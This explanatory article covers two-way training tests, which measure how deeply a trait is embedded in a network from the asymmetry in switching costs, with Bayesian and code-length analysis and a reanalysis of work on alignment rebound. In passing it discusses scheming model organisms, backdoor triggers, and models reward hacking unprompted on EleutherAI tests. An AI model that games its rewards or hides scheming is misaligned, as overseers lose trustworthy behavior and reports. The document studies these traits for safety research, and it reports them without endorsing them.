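# Asymmetric learnability as a measure of how deeply a trait is embedded in a neural network

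## What is a two-way training test, and what is it meant to measure?

A two-way training test compares how much training it takes to change a neural network's behavior in each of two opposite directions. The experimenter takes one starting network, trains one copy to show behavior A and another to show behavior B, then measures how much further training each copy needs to switch to the other's behavior. Suppose the A-model switches slowly and the B-model switches quickly. Sometimes this happens because A is more "deeply embedded", or because the network has a stronger prior for A, meaning that it favored A before it saw the training data in question. But the same result can have other causes, some of which have little to do with depth.

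To test the language in which a chat model replies, we train one copy on questions with English answers until it replies in English to nearly everything, and another copy on the same questions with Spanish answers. Then we swap the data. Suppose the English model needs 400 Spanish examples before it answers in Spanish 90% of the time, and the Spanish model needs only 50 English examples to answer in English as often (the figures are invented). These numbers of examples are the two switching costs. The learnability gap is the switching cost from A to B minus the switching cost from B to A. With English as A and Spanish as B, it is 350 examples.

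The materials for a two-way training test already exist. For *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers took a set of simple math word problems, had GPT-4o translate the worked answers into Spanish or French, and fine-tuned models on the result. They then gave the fine-tuned models 100 prompts sampled from a general chat collection and had GPT-4o judge the language of each reply. The change of prompts matters because a model that answers in Spanish only when asked about arithmetic has learned something narrower than a trait, meaning a disposition that shows across many prompts.

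A simpler variant of the test skips the A-model and the B-model and measures how fast the starting network learns each behavior. Another variant, the round trip, trains the A-model to do B and then A again, to see whether relearning A takes less training than learning it the first time. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues took an earlier and a later model from a single fine-tuning run and trained each on the other's outputs.

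Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* gives one reason to measure how deeply a trait is embedded. A scheming model would behave well where its developers can see it while pursuing aims they would reject. To study how to train such a trait away, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. The trait has sometimes been suspiciously easy to remove. For example, ordinary further training made some small models forget a hidden trigger for bad behavior. Real scheming might be just as easy to remove, or it might be harder because the planted trait was "shallow". Redwood Research therefore proposes practicing on habits that current models already have, such as gaming their tests, with the removal of innocuous habits as a baseline. This requires a way to tell a deeply ingrained habit from a shallow one. Developers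 would also benefit from knowing beforehand which good habits will last, since a little further fine-tuning can make a carefully trained model unsafe again.

### The training involved

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine its computations. In pretraining, an optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

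Both stages minimize cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. In base 2 the unit is the bit: a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3, and certainty costs nothing. For fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues write

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)],

where θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the desired answer, and E for the average over the dataset. Even a perfect model would not bring this to zero, because a question has many good Spanish answers and nobody can predict which one the dataset holds. That irreducible part is the entropy of the data. What remains after subtracting it is the excess loss, the only part that training can remove.

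Reinforcement learning does not use target answers. The model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The function usually has to be automatic, since people cannot grade every attempt, and it is often an imperfect proxy for an expert's judgment. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* defines reward hacking as behavior that earns high reward from such a function although its designer would have wanted the reward to be low. In a two-way test, the lack of target answers can be a problem because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally, so an English model that never tries Spanish may never start. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on Spanish answers from the first example.

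Loss measures how well a model fits particular answers. To measure how often the model shows a behavior, experimenters keep some prompts out of training, collect replies to them, and report the share that shows the behavior. This behavior rate can depend on how they classify ambiguous replies. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a study of a Finnish language model, found that the model tended to mix English and Finnish when a prompt called for a format such as JSON, so anyone measuring how often it answers in Finnish has to decide how to count the mixed replies.

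### Ways of scoring ease

There is no single agreed measure of how easily a model changed. The candidates include:

- The number of examples, or of optimizer steps, before the behavior rate crosses some threshold, such as 90%.
- The area under the learning curve, which plots the behavior rate against the amount of training and so gives credit for early progress.
- The loss at the end of a fixed amount of training.
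- The code length, which is the summed loss on each example, measured just before the model trains on it. The name comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver hold identical copies of the model and train them in step, this sum is roughly the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the dataset. L(B) is the code length of the B data from the starting model, and L(B|A) is its code length after training on A.
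- The distance that the weights moved.

These measures can give gaps of opposite sign for the same two models. Suppose the English model answers in Spanish 5% of the time after 100 examples and 95% of the time after 200. The Spanish model answers in English 60% of the time after 100 examples, 85% after 200 and 95% only after 400. The move to English is easier than the move to Spanish if the threshold is 50%, but harder if the threshold is 95%. It is also easier when measured by the area under the curve over all 400 examples.

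Final loss can mislead when the two sets of answers differ in entropy. If the English answers have an entropy of 1.0 bit per token and the Spanish ones 1.2, then final losses of 1.2 and 1.3 make English look better learned, although the excess loss is 0.2 bits for English and only 0.1 for Spanish. Behavior rates can level off near their maximum and hide differences that would still show in the loss. In the Finnish study, every model whose training mix held at least a fifth of the available Finnish data replied in Finnish at similar rates, all above 93%. The distance between two fixed points is the same in both directions, so the two runs can differ in distance only if they end in different places or take routes of different length.

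The choice of prompts also affects what the test measures. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned two models on examples of reward hacking and tested them on 13 kinds of exploit that were not in the training data. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that both models found about 35% of the exploits when a prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, one model still exploited in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally skilled at finding exploits but differed in their disposition to use them. A two-way test of a trait needs the unprompted figure because it measures that disposition.

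### What "deeply embedded" may mean

Even once the score is defined, "deeply embedded" could mean that the untrained network leans toward the trait, that the pretrained model does, or that the trait is hard to remove after fine-tuning has added it.

An untrained network can favor a behavior because its architecture and optimizer make some functions easier to fit than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses "prior" in this sense, with a model's prior taking effect through its inductive biases. Researchers still know rather little about these biases in practice. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists characterizing them as an open problem, including what distinguishes networks with different activation functions (the simple nonlinear operation inside each layer). It also notes that people still match architectures to data largely by trial and error.

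A pretrained model has already been trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and it represents some distinctions more accessibly than others. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this accessibility with probes, small classifiers that try to detect a feature from the model's internal activity. The easier a feature was to extract after pretraining, the less evidence the model needed in fine-tuning before it relied on that feature. They note that they have not shown this relationship to be causal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reported a similar bias in reinforcement learning.

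An asymmetry in a pretrained model can come from its pretraining rather than its architecture. Pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are better at copying a string forward than backward. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) traced this difference to the parts of the network that do the copying. The parts that fetch the item after an earlier match were stronger and more common than those that fetch the item before it. Fine-tuning could strengthen either kind and remove the asymmetry, so the architecture permits both skills, though an untrained transformer might not learn them at the same speed. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) make a similar point about ChatGPT in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. If ChatGPT learned a language well, nobody could tell whether the cause was its inductive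 biases or its earlier experience with that language. The prior strength of a trait in a pretrained model normally means the combined effect of architecture and pretraining.

An experimenter can make a trait resistant to removal by training it in for longer, or on a wider range of prompts, even if the starting model had no prior leaning toward it.

The gap of 350 examples, with 400 needed in one direction and 50 in the other, could have any of three causes. English verbs take fewer endings than Spanish ones, so a network biased toward short rules might learn English faster even from random weights. More plausibly, the starting model had read mostly English, so training on Spanish had to overcome a habit while training on English only had to revive one. Or perhaps the experimenter trained the English model on ten thousand examples and the Spanish model on five hundred, and this alone made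 the English model harder to change. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to change the setup by starting from random weights, starting from a model that has read mostly Spanish, or giving the two models equal training before the swap.

### Savings and preparedness

Psychologists were measuring memory and instinct by the cost of learning long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus studied lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and recorded how much less work it took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his savings score as

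Q = (L − L_t) / L,

where L is the time the first learning took and L_t the time needed to relearn after a delay t. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a score of 0 that relearning took as long as learning. After 24 hours Ebbinghaus's figure was 0.337. He also varied the amount of practice: lists that took him 1,270 seconds to learn with no earlier practice took 454 seconds if he had gone through them 64 times the day before.

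Murre and Chessa prove that if memory strength grows linearly with study time, savings track the decay of a memory regardless of its initial strength. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption closely, but the learning curves of neural networks are seldom linear, and without linearity the sizes of two savings scores cannot be properly compared. A model with savings of 0.6 has not necessarily kept twice as much as a model with savings of 0.3. Savings scores can also be unreliable when the learner must reach perfect recall, and a lower criterion, such as 80% or 50% correct, helps.

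In a 1970 article (also available in Spanish as *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*), Martin Seligman used the difficulty of first learning to define how prepared an animal is to form an association. The less input the animal needs, such as the number of trials, before the response reliably appears, the more prepared it is. Associations fall on a continuum from prepared through unprepared to contraprepared. Rats readily connect a taste with illness, even after a long delay, but have great trouble connecting a taste with an electric shock. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) traces the idea to vomiting some hours after eating a steak with sauce béarnaise. The sauce, but not the steak, disgusted him for the next 13 years, even though he knew that stomach flu was going around.

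Seligman's aversion formed quickly and faded slowly, and he argued that prepared associations generally do both. The two-way test relies on a similar inference, that if a behavior is easy to install and hard to remove, the network must have been predisposed to it from the start. Psychologists have tested Seligman's claim in studies of fear, using stimuli such as snakes and spiders, and *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes the support for it as varying.

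## Why would ease of learning reveal the strength of a prior?

Seligman inferred how prepared an animal was to learn an association from how quickly the animal learned it. For a Bayesian learner, this inference can be made exact. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and multiplies it by how well the hypothesis predicts each example. Only the prior and these predictions affect the result, so if the examples of two behaviors are equally informative, a difference in how many the learner needs can only come from the prior.

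Suppose the learner weighs two hypotheses about what it should do: answer in English (A) or answer in Spanish (B). In logarithms, Bayes' theorem is an addition:

log₂ [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log₂ [P(A) / P(B)] + log₂ [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, λ, and the second is the evidence. If each Spanish example adds e bits of evidence for B, the preference for English reverses after λ/e examples. With prior odds of about a thousand to one for English (λ = 10 bits) and half a bit per example, that takes 20 examples.

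In a two-way test, each copy first trains on n examples of its own language. The English copy is then at λ + ne bits in favor of English, so it needs n + λ/e Spanish examples to reach even odds. The Spanish copy is at ne − λ bits in favor of Spanish, so it needs n − λ/e English examples. The gap between these two numbers is 2λ/e, which does not depend on n. On this reading, the invented gap of 350 examples between English and Spanish would mean a prior worth 175 examples. Using a threshold of 90% instead of even odds adds the same amount to both numbers, so the gap stays the same.

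The cancellation fails when the two kinds of example carry different amounts of evidence. Suppose a learner has no preference (λ = 0), and each copy is trained on 100 examples, with 2 bits of evidence in every English example and 1 bit in every Spanish one. The English copy ends up 200 bits in favor of English and needs 200 Spanish examples to return to even. The Spanish copy ends up 100 bits in favor of Spanish and needs only 50 English examples. The gap is 150 examples even though the prior favors neither language, and more training before the swap would widen it. Such an imbalance can easily arise by accident. A reply of "No" or "42" fits both languages equally well, so it provides no evidence for either, and one dataset may contain more such replies than the other.

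### Counting examples in the prompt

Whether language models add up evidence in this way is easiest to check in the prompt, where an experimenter can insert examples one at a time while the weights stay fixed. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions answered in the manner of some persona, such as a psychopathic one, and recorded how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same manner. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations, which on their account shifts the prior log-odds by a constant. Their formula for the number of examples at which the persona takes over is

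N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)),

where b is the prior log-odds of the persona, am the shift from a vector of strength m, γ the evidence in the first example, and α a discount for repetition. Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97.

When α is zero, N* is the ratio of prior to evidence. But evidence accumulated more slowly as examples were added, so α had to be positive. If α were one half, doubling the prior log-odds against a persona would quadruple the number of examples needed, so the ratio of two example counts would overstate the difference between the priors.

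Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, separate the prior from two other things that affect how fast a model learns from examples: how well it knows each task, and how efficiently it uses each example. They fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, and concluded that tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but left the model just as able to learn it from examples. A good fit does not prove that a model is Bayesian. On their small GPT-2-style models, a plain logistic curve fitted the complete data slightly better than the Bayesian law, but the Bayesian law predicted better when they extrapolated from the first 5% of each curve.

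### The code-length identity

A more general result holds for code length. It allows any number of hypotheses, and the amount of evidence can vary between examples. It requires only a learner that ignores the order of its data, as a Bayesian learner does when the examples are independent draws under each of its hypotheses.

Let A and B now stand for the two datasets. The probability of seeing both is the same whichever comes first:

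P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B).

Code length is the negative logarithm of probability, so the products become sums,

L(A) + L(B|A) = L(B) + L(A|B),

and rearranging gives

L(B|A) − L(A|B) = L(B) − L(A).

The left side is the learnability gap in bits, which takes a full two-way test to measure. The right side contains two code lengths from the starting model. If the learner ignores order, an experimenter can find the gap without the swap by training two fresh copies of the starting model, one on each dataset. If such a learner leaves A slowly and B quickly, the only reason is that A was easier to learn in the first place.

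The two-way test becomes informative when the identity fails. Write the departure as

D = [L(A) + L(B|A)] − [L(B) + L(A|B)].

D measures path dependence in bits. A positive D means that the gap is larger than the starting model's initial biases can explain, so something about the order of training made A harder to leave. A D of zero is weaker evidence that order doesn't matter, since two orders of training can take the same total number of bits and still produce different networks.

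A learner that only has to predict whether the next example will be A or B makes the sums easy to follow. Give it a Beta(9,1) prior on A, which amounts to starting as if it had already seen nine A's and one B. After a further a examples of A and b of B, it assigns the next A a probability of (9 + a)/(10 + a + b). The first A therefore has probability 9/10 and costs 0.15 bits, while a first B would cost 3.32. Ten A examples cost

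L(A) = −log₂(9/10 × 10/11 × … × 18/19) = log₂(19/9) = 1.08 bits,

and ten B examples cost

L(B) = −log₂(1/10 × 2/11 × … × 10/19) = log₂ 92,378 = 16.50 bits.

If the ten A's come first, the first B takes 4.32 bits instead of 3.32, and all ten B's take L(B|A) = 24.26 bits. In the reverse order, the ten A's take L(A|B) = 8.84 bits. The two-way gap is 24.26 − 8.84 = 15.42 bits, which equals the gap from the starting model (16.50 − 1.08).

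The same calculation for two other priors, again in bits, separates things that the word "embedded" tends to run together:

| Prior on A | A from the start | B from the start | B after A | A after B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 18.43 | 18.43 | 0 |
| Beta(9,1) | 1.08 | 16.50 | 24.26 | 8.84 | 15.42 |
| Beta(90,10) | 1.45 | 28.78 | 30.10 | 2.77 | 27.33 |

The Beta(1,1) learner starts with no preference, but after ten examples of one behavior, learning the other is more than five times as hard as it was at the start. Great difficulty switching in one direction may therefore show only that the earlier training worked. The other two learners both start with a 90% chance of A, so counting their initial behaviors would not distinguish them. Beta(90,10) has the larger gap because each example changes it less. This resistance to change already shows in the difficulty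 of learning B from the start, before any A-model exists.

### Summed training loss and marginal likelihood

A neural network's training losses add up to a code length, even though the network has no explicit prior that an experimenter could look up. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that this sum can be small. Sending the labels of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset, takes 199 kilobits if every digit is treated as equally likely. It took 4.1 kilobits with a network that they retrained as the labels arrived, a method called prequential coding. For the small color images of CIFAR10, the same method reduced the code length from 166 kilobits to 45.3. A variational code, which trains the network explicitly to minimize an upper bound on the code length, needed 22.2 kilobits for MNIST and 89.0 for CIFAR10.

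These totals include the information needed to describe the network as well as the labels, because the receiver ends up with a trained network even though nobody has sent any weights. Blier and Ollivier offered this as an intuition. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, from October 2026, proves it by showing that the part of the code length that exceeds a fixed comparison model's code length is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. A behavior is easy to learn in this sense when the network needs little information from the data to learn it.

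For an exact Bayesian learner, the summed loss has another name. It is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the whole dataset. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, start from the decomposition

log P(D) = Σ log P(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁).

The negative of the sum is the code length, or the area under the curve of training losses. If a learner predicts well after a few examples, this area is small, so its prior must have given the data a high probability. This is the most direct form of the claim that learning speed reveals the prior.

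Lyle and colleagues proved that gradient descent can estimate a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood for linear models and for infinitely wide neural networks. The procedure draws random initial weights, trains to convergence on the examples so far, and records the loss on the next example, starting from new random weights each time. The estimate is too low when it uses one network at a time, and averaging the predictions of several networks narrows the gap. The gap can depend on the order of the data, so a single network can violate the code-length identity even if it is a perfect sample from the Bayesian posterior (the updated probabilities) at every step.

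For ordinary networks, they offered a conjecture and some early evidence. Among small image classifiers trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, those with a lower summed training loss also had a lower test loss. This connects the sum to generalization, but it doesn't show whether the sum matches the marginal likelihood, which is intractable for such networks.

Raw code length, like raw loss, includes the entropy of the data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, proposed surplus description length, which subtracts the best achievable loss L* from every term:

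SDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL*,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the update and n the number of examples. Their second measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to bring the loss down to a chosen level ε. The two correspond to the area and the threshold as ways of scoring a two-way test.

L* is usually unknown, so Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the final model's test loss, which is measurable. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If the training labels are random, their measure has an expected value of zero, because nothing in the labels helps to predict new ones. They stress that the result depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. For instance, a higher learning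 rate may raise the early losses and still lead to a better final model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar subtraction to estimate how much information a trained model holds, but warns that the estimate is not rigorous.

### Where speed and marginal likelihood part

In the result of Lyle and colleagues, training faster means having a smaller total loss, which doesn't always mean taking fewer steps. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, show that models that train faster do not always have the higher marginal likelihood. Suppose one learner loses 12 bits on the first example and 0.1 on each of the next nine, while another loses 1 bit on each of the first eight and 0.1 on each of the last two. The first learns the behavior after one example and the second after eight, but their total losses are 12.9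 and 8.2 bits, so the slower learner gave the data a higher prior probability.

A pretrained language model may well resemble the fast learner. It almost never answers an English question in Spanish, so its loss on the first Spanish example is very high, but it can already write Spanish and may need only a few examples to switch. Donoway and colleagues describe an idealized version in which a single example rules out every hypothesis but one. An experimenter who counts examples would then call the behavior easy to install, while one who sums the losses might call it improbable under the prior. Both would be right, because the model initially gives the behavior a low probability but needs few examples to learn it.

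Lotfi and colleagues mainly examined the use of the marginal likelihood to choose between trained models. The marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the data, and they found cases among neural network architectures where a higher value went with worse generalization. They therefore drop the first terms of the sum that makes up the log marginal likelihood, keeping only the predictions made after the learner has seen some data. This conditional version tracks generalization better but suits a two-way test less well, because the early terms hold much of the information about the prior and the code-length identity needs every term.

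### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

This would apply to neural networks if training them amounted to Bayesian inference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimizer, which adjusts the weights using one small batch of data at a time. They trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random weights, stopped each when it classified the training set perfectly, and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared. They then estimated each pattern's Bayesian posterior probability, which is how probable it would be if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training set. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude between patterns, and they matched the frequencies from training well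 for several architectures, datasets and optimizers. The choice of optimizer and batch size caused smaller differences.

The experiment by Mingard and colleagues is good evidence that the architecture's prior largely determines which function a network ends up learning. It is weaker evidence about learning speed, which they did not measure. Their networks learned binary classification tasks starting from weights drawn at random from a broad distribution, whereas fine-tuning starts from a single set of pretrained weights and usually stops after a short run.

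Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is probably false for real networks. A variant of SGD with added noise satisfies it in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. They prefer the weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the initial distribution. This share is tiny for the language model Pythia 31M, where they estimate the chance of drawing random weights that behave almost exactly like the trained model at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Networks that had overfitted their data occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized, as the weaker hypothesis predicts.

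Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a similar compromise for long training runs. With reasonable settings, the weights settle into a Bayesian posterior modified to account for which regions the optimizer can reach. This matters for a two-way test because an A-model and a B-model start their second round of training in different places and may not be able to reach the same regions. A few hundred fine-tuning examples may also be far too few for the weights to settle.

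### What fine-tuning does to the assumptions

The inference from ease of learning to the strength of a prior relies on three assumptions, which are that each example carries equal evidence, the two datasets have equal entropy, and the learner ignores the order of examples. Real fine-tuning can violate all three. The code-length identity fails if the learner is sensitive to order. It still holds if evidence or entropy is unequal, but the gap L(B) − L(A) then reflects the datasets as well as the prior.

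The order of examples affects a language model's predictions even in the prompt, where no optimizer is involved. Shuffling independent examples should not change a Bayesian learner's predictions, and filling in missing examples from its own predictions should not change them on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports violations of the second requirement in several leading model families. But *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that a model can fail such tests and still have a total code length close to the Bayesian one. If the total for each order is within δ bits of the Bayesian total, D cannot exceed 2δ.

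When training changes the weights, a short calculation shows where D comes from. Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the starting model's losses on one batch of each dataset, g_A and g_B the gradients of those losses (the directions in which they rise fastest), and H_A and H_B their curvatures. After one plain gradient step of size η on A, the loss on B is approximately

ℓ_B − η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A.

Swapping the letters gives the loss on A after a step on B. The middle term is the same in both, since it measures only how far the two gradients agree. It cancels, and what remains is

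D ≈ ½η² (g_Aᵀ H_B g_A − g_Bᵀ H_A g_B).

For very small steps, plain gradient descent satisfies the identity almost exactly, whether or not it is Bayesian. With larger steps, D depends on the size of the gradients and on how sharply each loss curves along the other's gradient.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives a related formula for the weights themselves. After one step on each dataset, the two orders leave the weights apart by

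θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

He used it to predict which order of training on two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. In instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% of the time after 20, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these language-model experiments trained only 1 to 2% of the weights, all in the final layer.

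Common optimizers make the order of training examples matter more. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients, and the weight it gives a gradient depends on when that gradient arrives. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), order effects then scale roughly with the learning rate η instead of η². At a learning rate of 0.0001, these two scalings differ by a factor of ten thousand, ignoring other constants.

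The formula also becomes less reliable over realistic amounts of training. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) reports a test on six pairs of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model. A score computed from the starting weights correlated negatively with the true ranking of the order effects by size (rank correlations of −0.54 after one pass through the data and −0.60 after three). Six pairs are too few to establish a reversal, but in four of them the better order changed between one pass and three, so no fixed score could have predicted the better order at both points.

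Order effects are often divided by the total distance the weights moved, which causes a further problem when the two behaviors are opposites. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) notes that this ratio can become large merely because the two gradients nearly cancel and the total movement is small. The gradients for English and Spanish answers to the same questions may nearly cancel, because each raises the probability of words that the other lowers. Reporting D in bits avoids the division, but finding D after a realistic amount of fine-tuning requires training in both orders and adding up the losses.

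## What happened when language models were trained in both directions?

Published experiments rarely report the losses needed to calculate D. The best-known attempt to compare two directions of training is by Ji and colleagues, whose paper won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading language technology conference. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a pretrained model resists fine-tuning that would change its behavior (resistance) and a fine-tuned model quickly returns toward its pretrained state when further training disturbs it (rebound). Their evidence for rebound is fairly good, but they have much weaker evidence that backward training is easier because pretraining embedded the old behavior more deeply.

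### Resistance

The resistance experiment compares moving forward along a fine-tuning run with moving back:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model once through a dataset and save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each third of the data.
2. Give each checkpoint prompts that were not in the training data, and collect its replies.
3. Train an earlier checkpoint on the replies of a later one (forward).
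4. Train the later checkpoint on the replies of the earlier one (backward).
5. Compare the two training losses.

Ji and colleagues did this with three models (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, where "7B" means 7 billion weights) and three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BeaverTails contains prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They compared three pairs of checkpoints for each combination of model and dataset, and the backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons.

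The gap between backward and forward loss varied widely. For Llama3-8B on Alpaca, moving between the second and third checkpoints gave a loss of 0.2268 backward and 0.3229 forward. For Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA, the same pair gave 0.1719 and 0.1721. The gap was below 0.01 in ten of the 27 comparisons, including six of the nine on BeaverTails, the dataset closest to safety training. Ji and colleagues don't report how much the loss varied between repeated runs, so the smallest gaps may be noise.

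The 27 comparisons come from only nine fine-tuning runs, but nine out of nine would still be unlikely by chance, so something systematic made the backward losses lower. It need not have been a pull toward pretraining, because none of these checkpoints is the pretrained model and no two of them have opposite traits. After a third of the Alpaca data, a model already follows instructions, and the rest of the run refines how it does so. The third checkpoint has also already passed through the state of the first, so moving backward may be easier for the same reason that relearning is easier than learning.

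### What excess loss would show

The two losses in each comparison are measured on different texts, and each includes the entropy of its text. If early checkpoints produce more predictable replies, for instance by repeating themselves, the backward loss will be lower even when both models have learned their targets equally well. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) uses an extreme case as a benchmark, in which each string A leads to one string B, but each B could have come from K different A's. With K = 8, a perfect model has a loss of zero when predicting B from A and 3 bits when predicting A from B.

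Here the entropy of the target text would be easy to estimate, because the checkpoint that generated the replies still exists. If it sampled them from its own unmodified probabilities, its average loss on them estimates their entropy. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, moving between the first two checkpoints gave losses of 0.1589 backward and 0.2018 forward. If the entropies were, hypothetically, 0.12 backward and 0.17 forward, subtracting them would leave excess losses of 0.039 and 0.032, so forward would be the easier direction. If the entropies were equal, backward would be easier by the full 0.043 difference in loss.

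The published losses already allow one comparison in which entropy cancels. The first and third checkpoints both trained on the replies of the second, so one moved forward and the other backward toward the same text. Each cell gives the forward loss and then the backward loss:

| Model | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.2018 / 0.1953 | 0.2069 / 0.1719 | 0.2809 / 0.2654 |
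| Llama2-13B | 0.1958 / 0.2149 | 0.1830 / 0.1544 | 0.2439 / 0.2320 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2573 / 0.2268 | 0.2256 / 0.2100 | 0.2156 / 0.2008 |

The backward loss is lower in eight of the nine cases, so entropy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The distance between checkpoints could be, because fine-tuning often changes a model most at the start. If that happened here, the third checkpoint began closer to the second than the first did.

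Distance mattered in these runs. When two checkpoints on the same side of a third were trained on its replies, the nearer one had the lower loss in 15 of 18 cases. Ji and colleagues argue the opposite in their appendix. They say that if ordinary transfer of learning explained their results, the second checkpoint should learn the third's replies more easily than the first does, and they cite Alpaca as a case where it did not. But in their table, the second checkpoint had the lower loss in seven of nine cases, and both exceptions were on Alpaca.

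A reanalysis would therefore need each checkpoint's excess loss before training as well as after. A faster fall in loss in the backward direction would be evidence of resistance if both directions started with the same excess loss. If the later checkpoint simply starts closer to its target, its lower final loss is weak evidence of how either model responds to training.

Ji and colleagues also report a comparison based on KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and has no entropy term. With Llama2-7B, the figure for the first and second checkpoints was 0.4568 forward and 0.2796 backward. For the second and third, it was 0.3778 forward and 0.2752 backward. This looks like the missing test, but they don't make clear whether the figure is the distance remaining after training or the change training produced. If it is the change, the larger forward figure would mean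 that forward training moved the model more.

### Rebound

The rebound experiment does use opposite behaviors. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the model continues the first few words of a review, and a classifier determines whether the result is positive. On BeaverTails, a separate model scores the safety of the trained model's answers. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind.

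Models with more positive training started better, fell faster and ended worse. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute this to resistance as the model gets close to its pretrained behavior, but a score that approaches its floor will flatten even without such resistance.

They also measured a switching cost in examples. After the safe training, they counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring the model's output distribution back to within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the base model:

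| Safe examples first | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 961 | 844 | 801 | 729 |
| Gemma-2B | 923 | 853 | 709 | 598 |

If safe and unsafe examples carried equal evidence, the simple Bayesian learner of the previous section would need one more unsafe example for every extra safe one. With ten times as much safe training, Llama2-7B instead needed 24% less unsafe training to return to the base model, and Gemma-2B needed 35% less. Becoming reliably unsafe may take a different amount of training.

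Ji and colleagues also ran the reverse order on IMDb, training three Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) on negative reviews first and positive ones second. Models with more negative training started out more negative and ended up more positive, which reversed the earlier pattern. Rebound can therefore follow training on bad behavior as well as good. A safe model that quickly becomes unsafe may only be losing what its last round of training added, so the speed of the change does not show that the pretrained model favored unsafe answers. Measuring such a preference would require comparing how much training it takes to switch in each direction, and Ji and colleagues do not report that comparison.

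The effect also appeared on IMDb when the second round reversed the behavior with each of four methods that learn from rewards or preferences (PPO, DPO, KTO and SimPO) instead of supervised fine-tuning.

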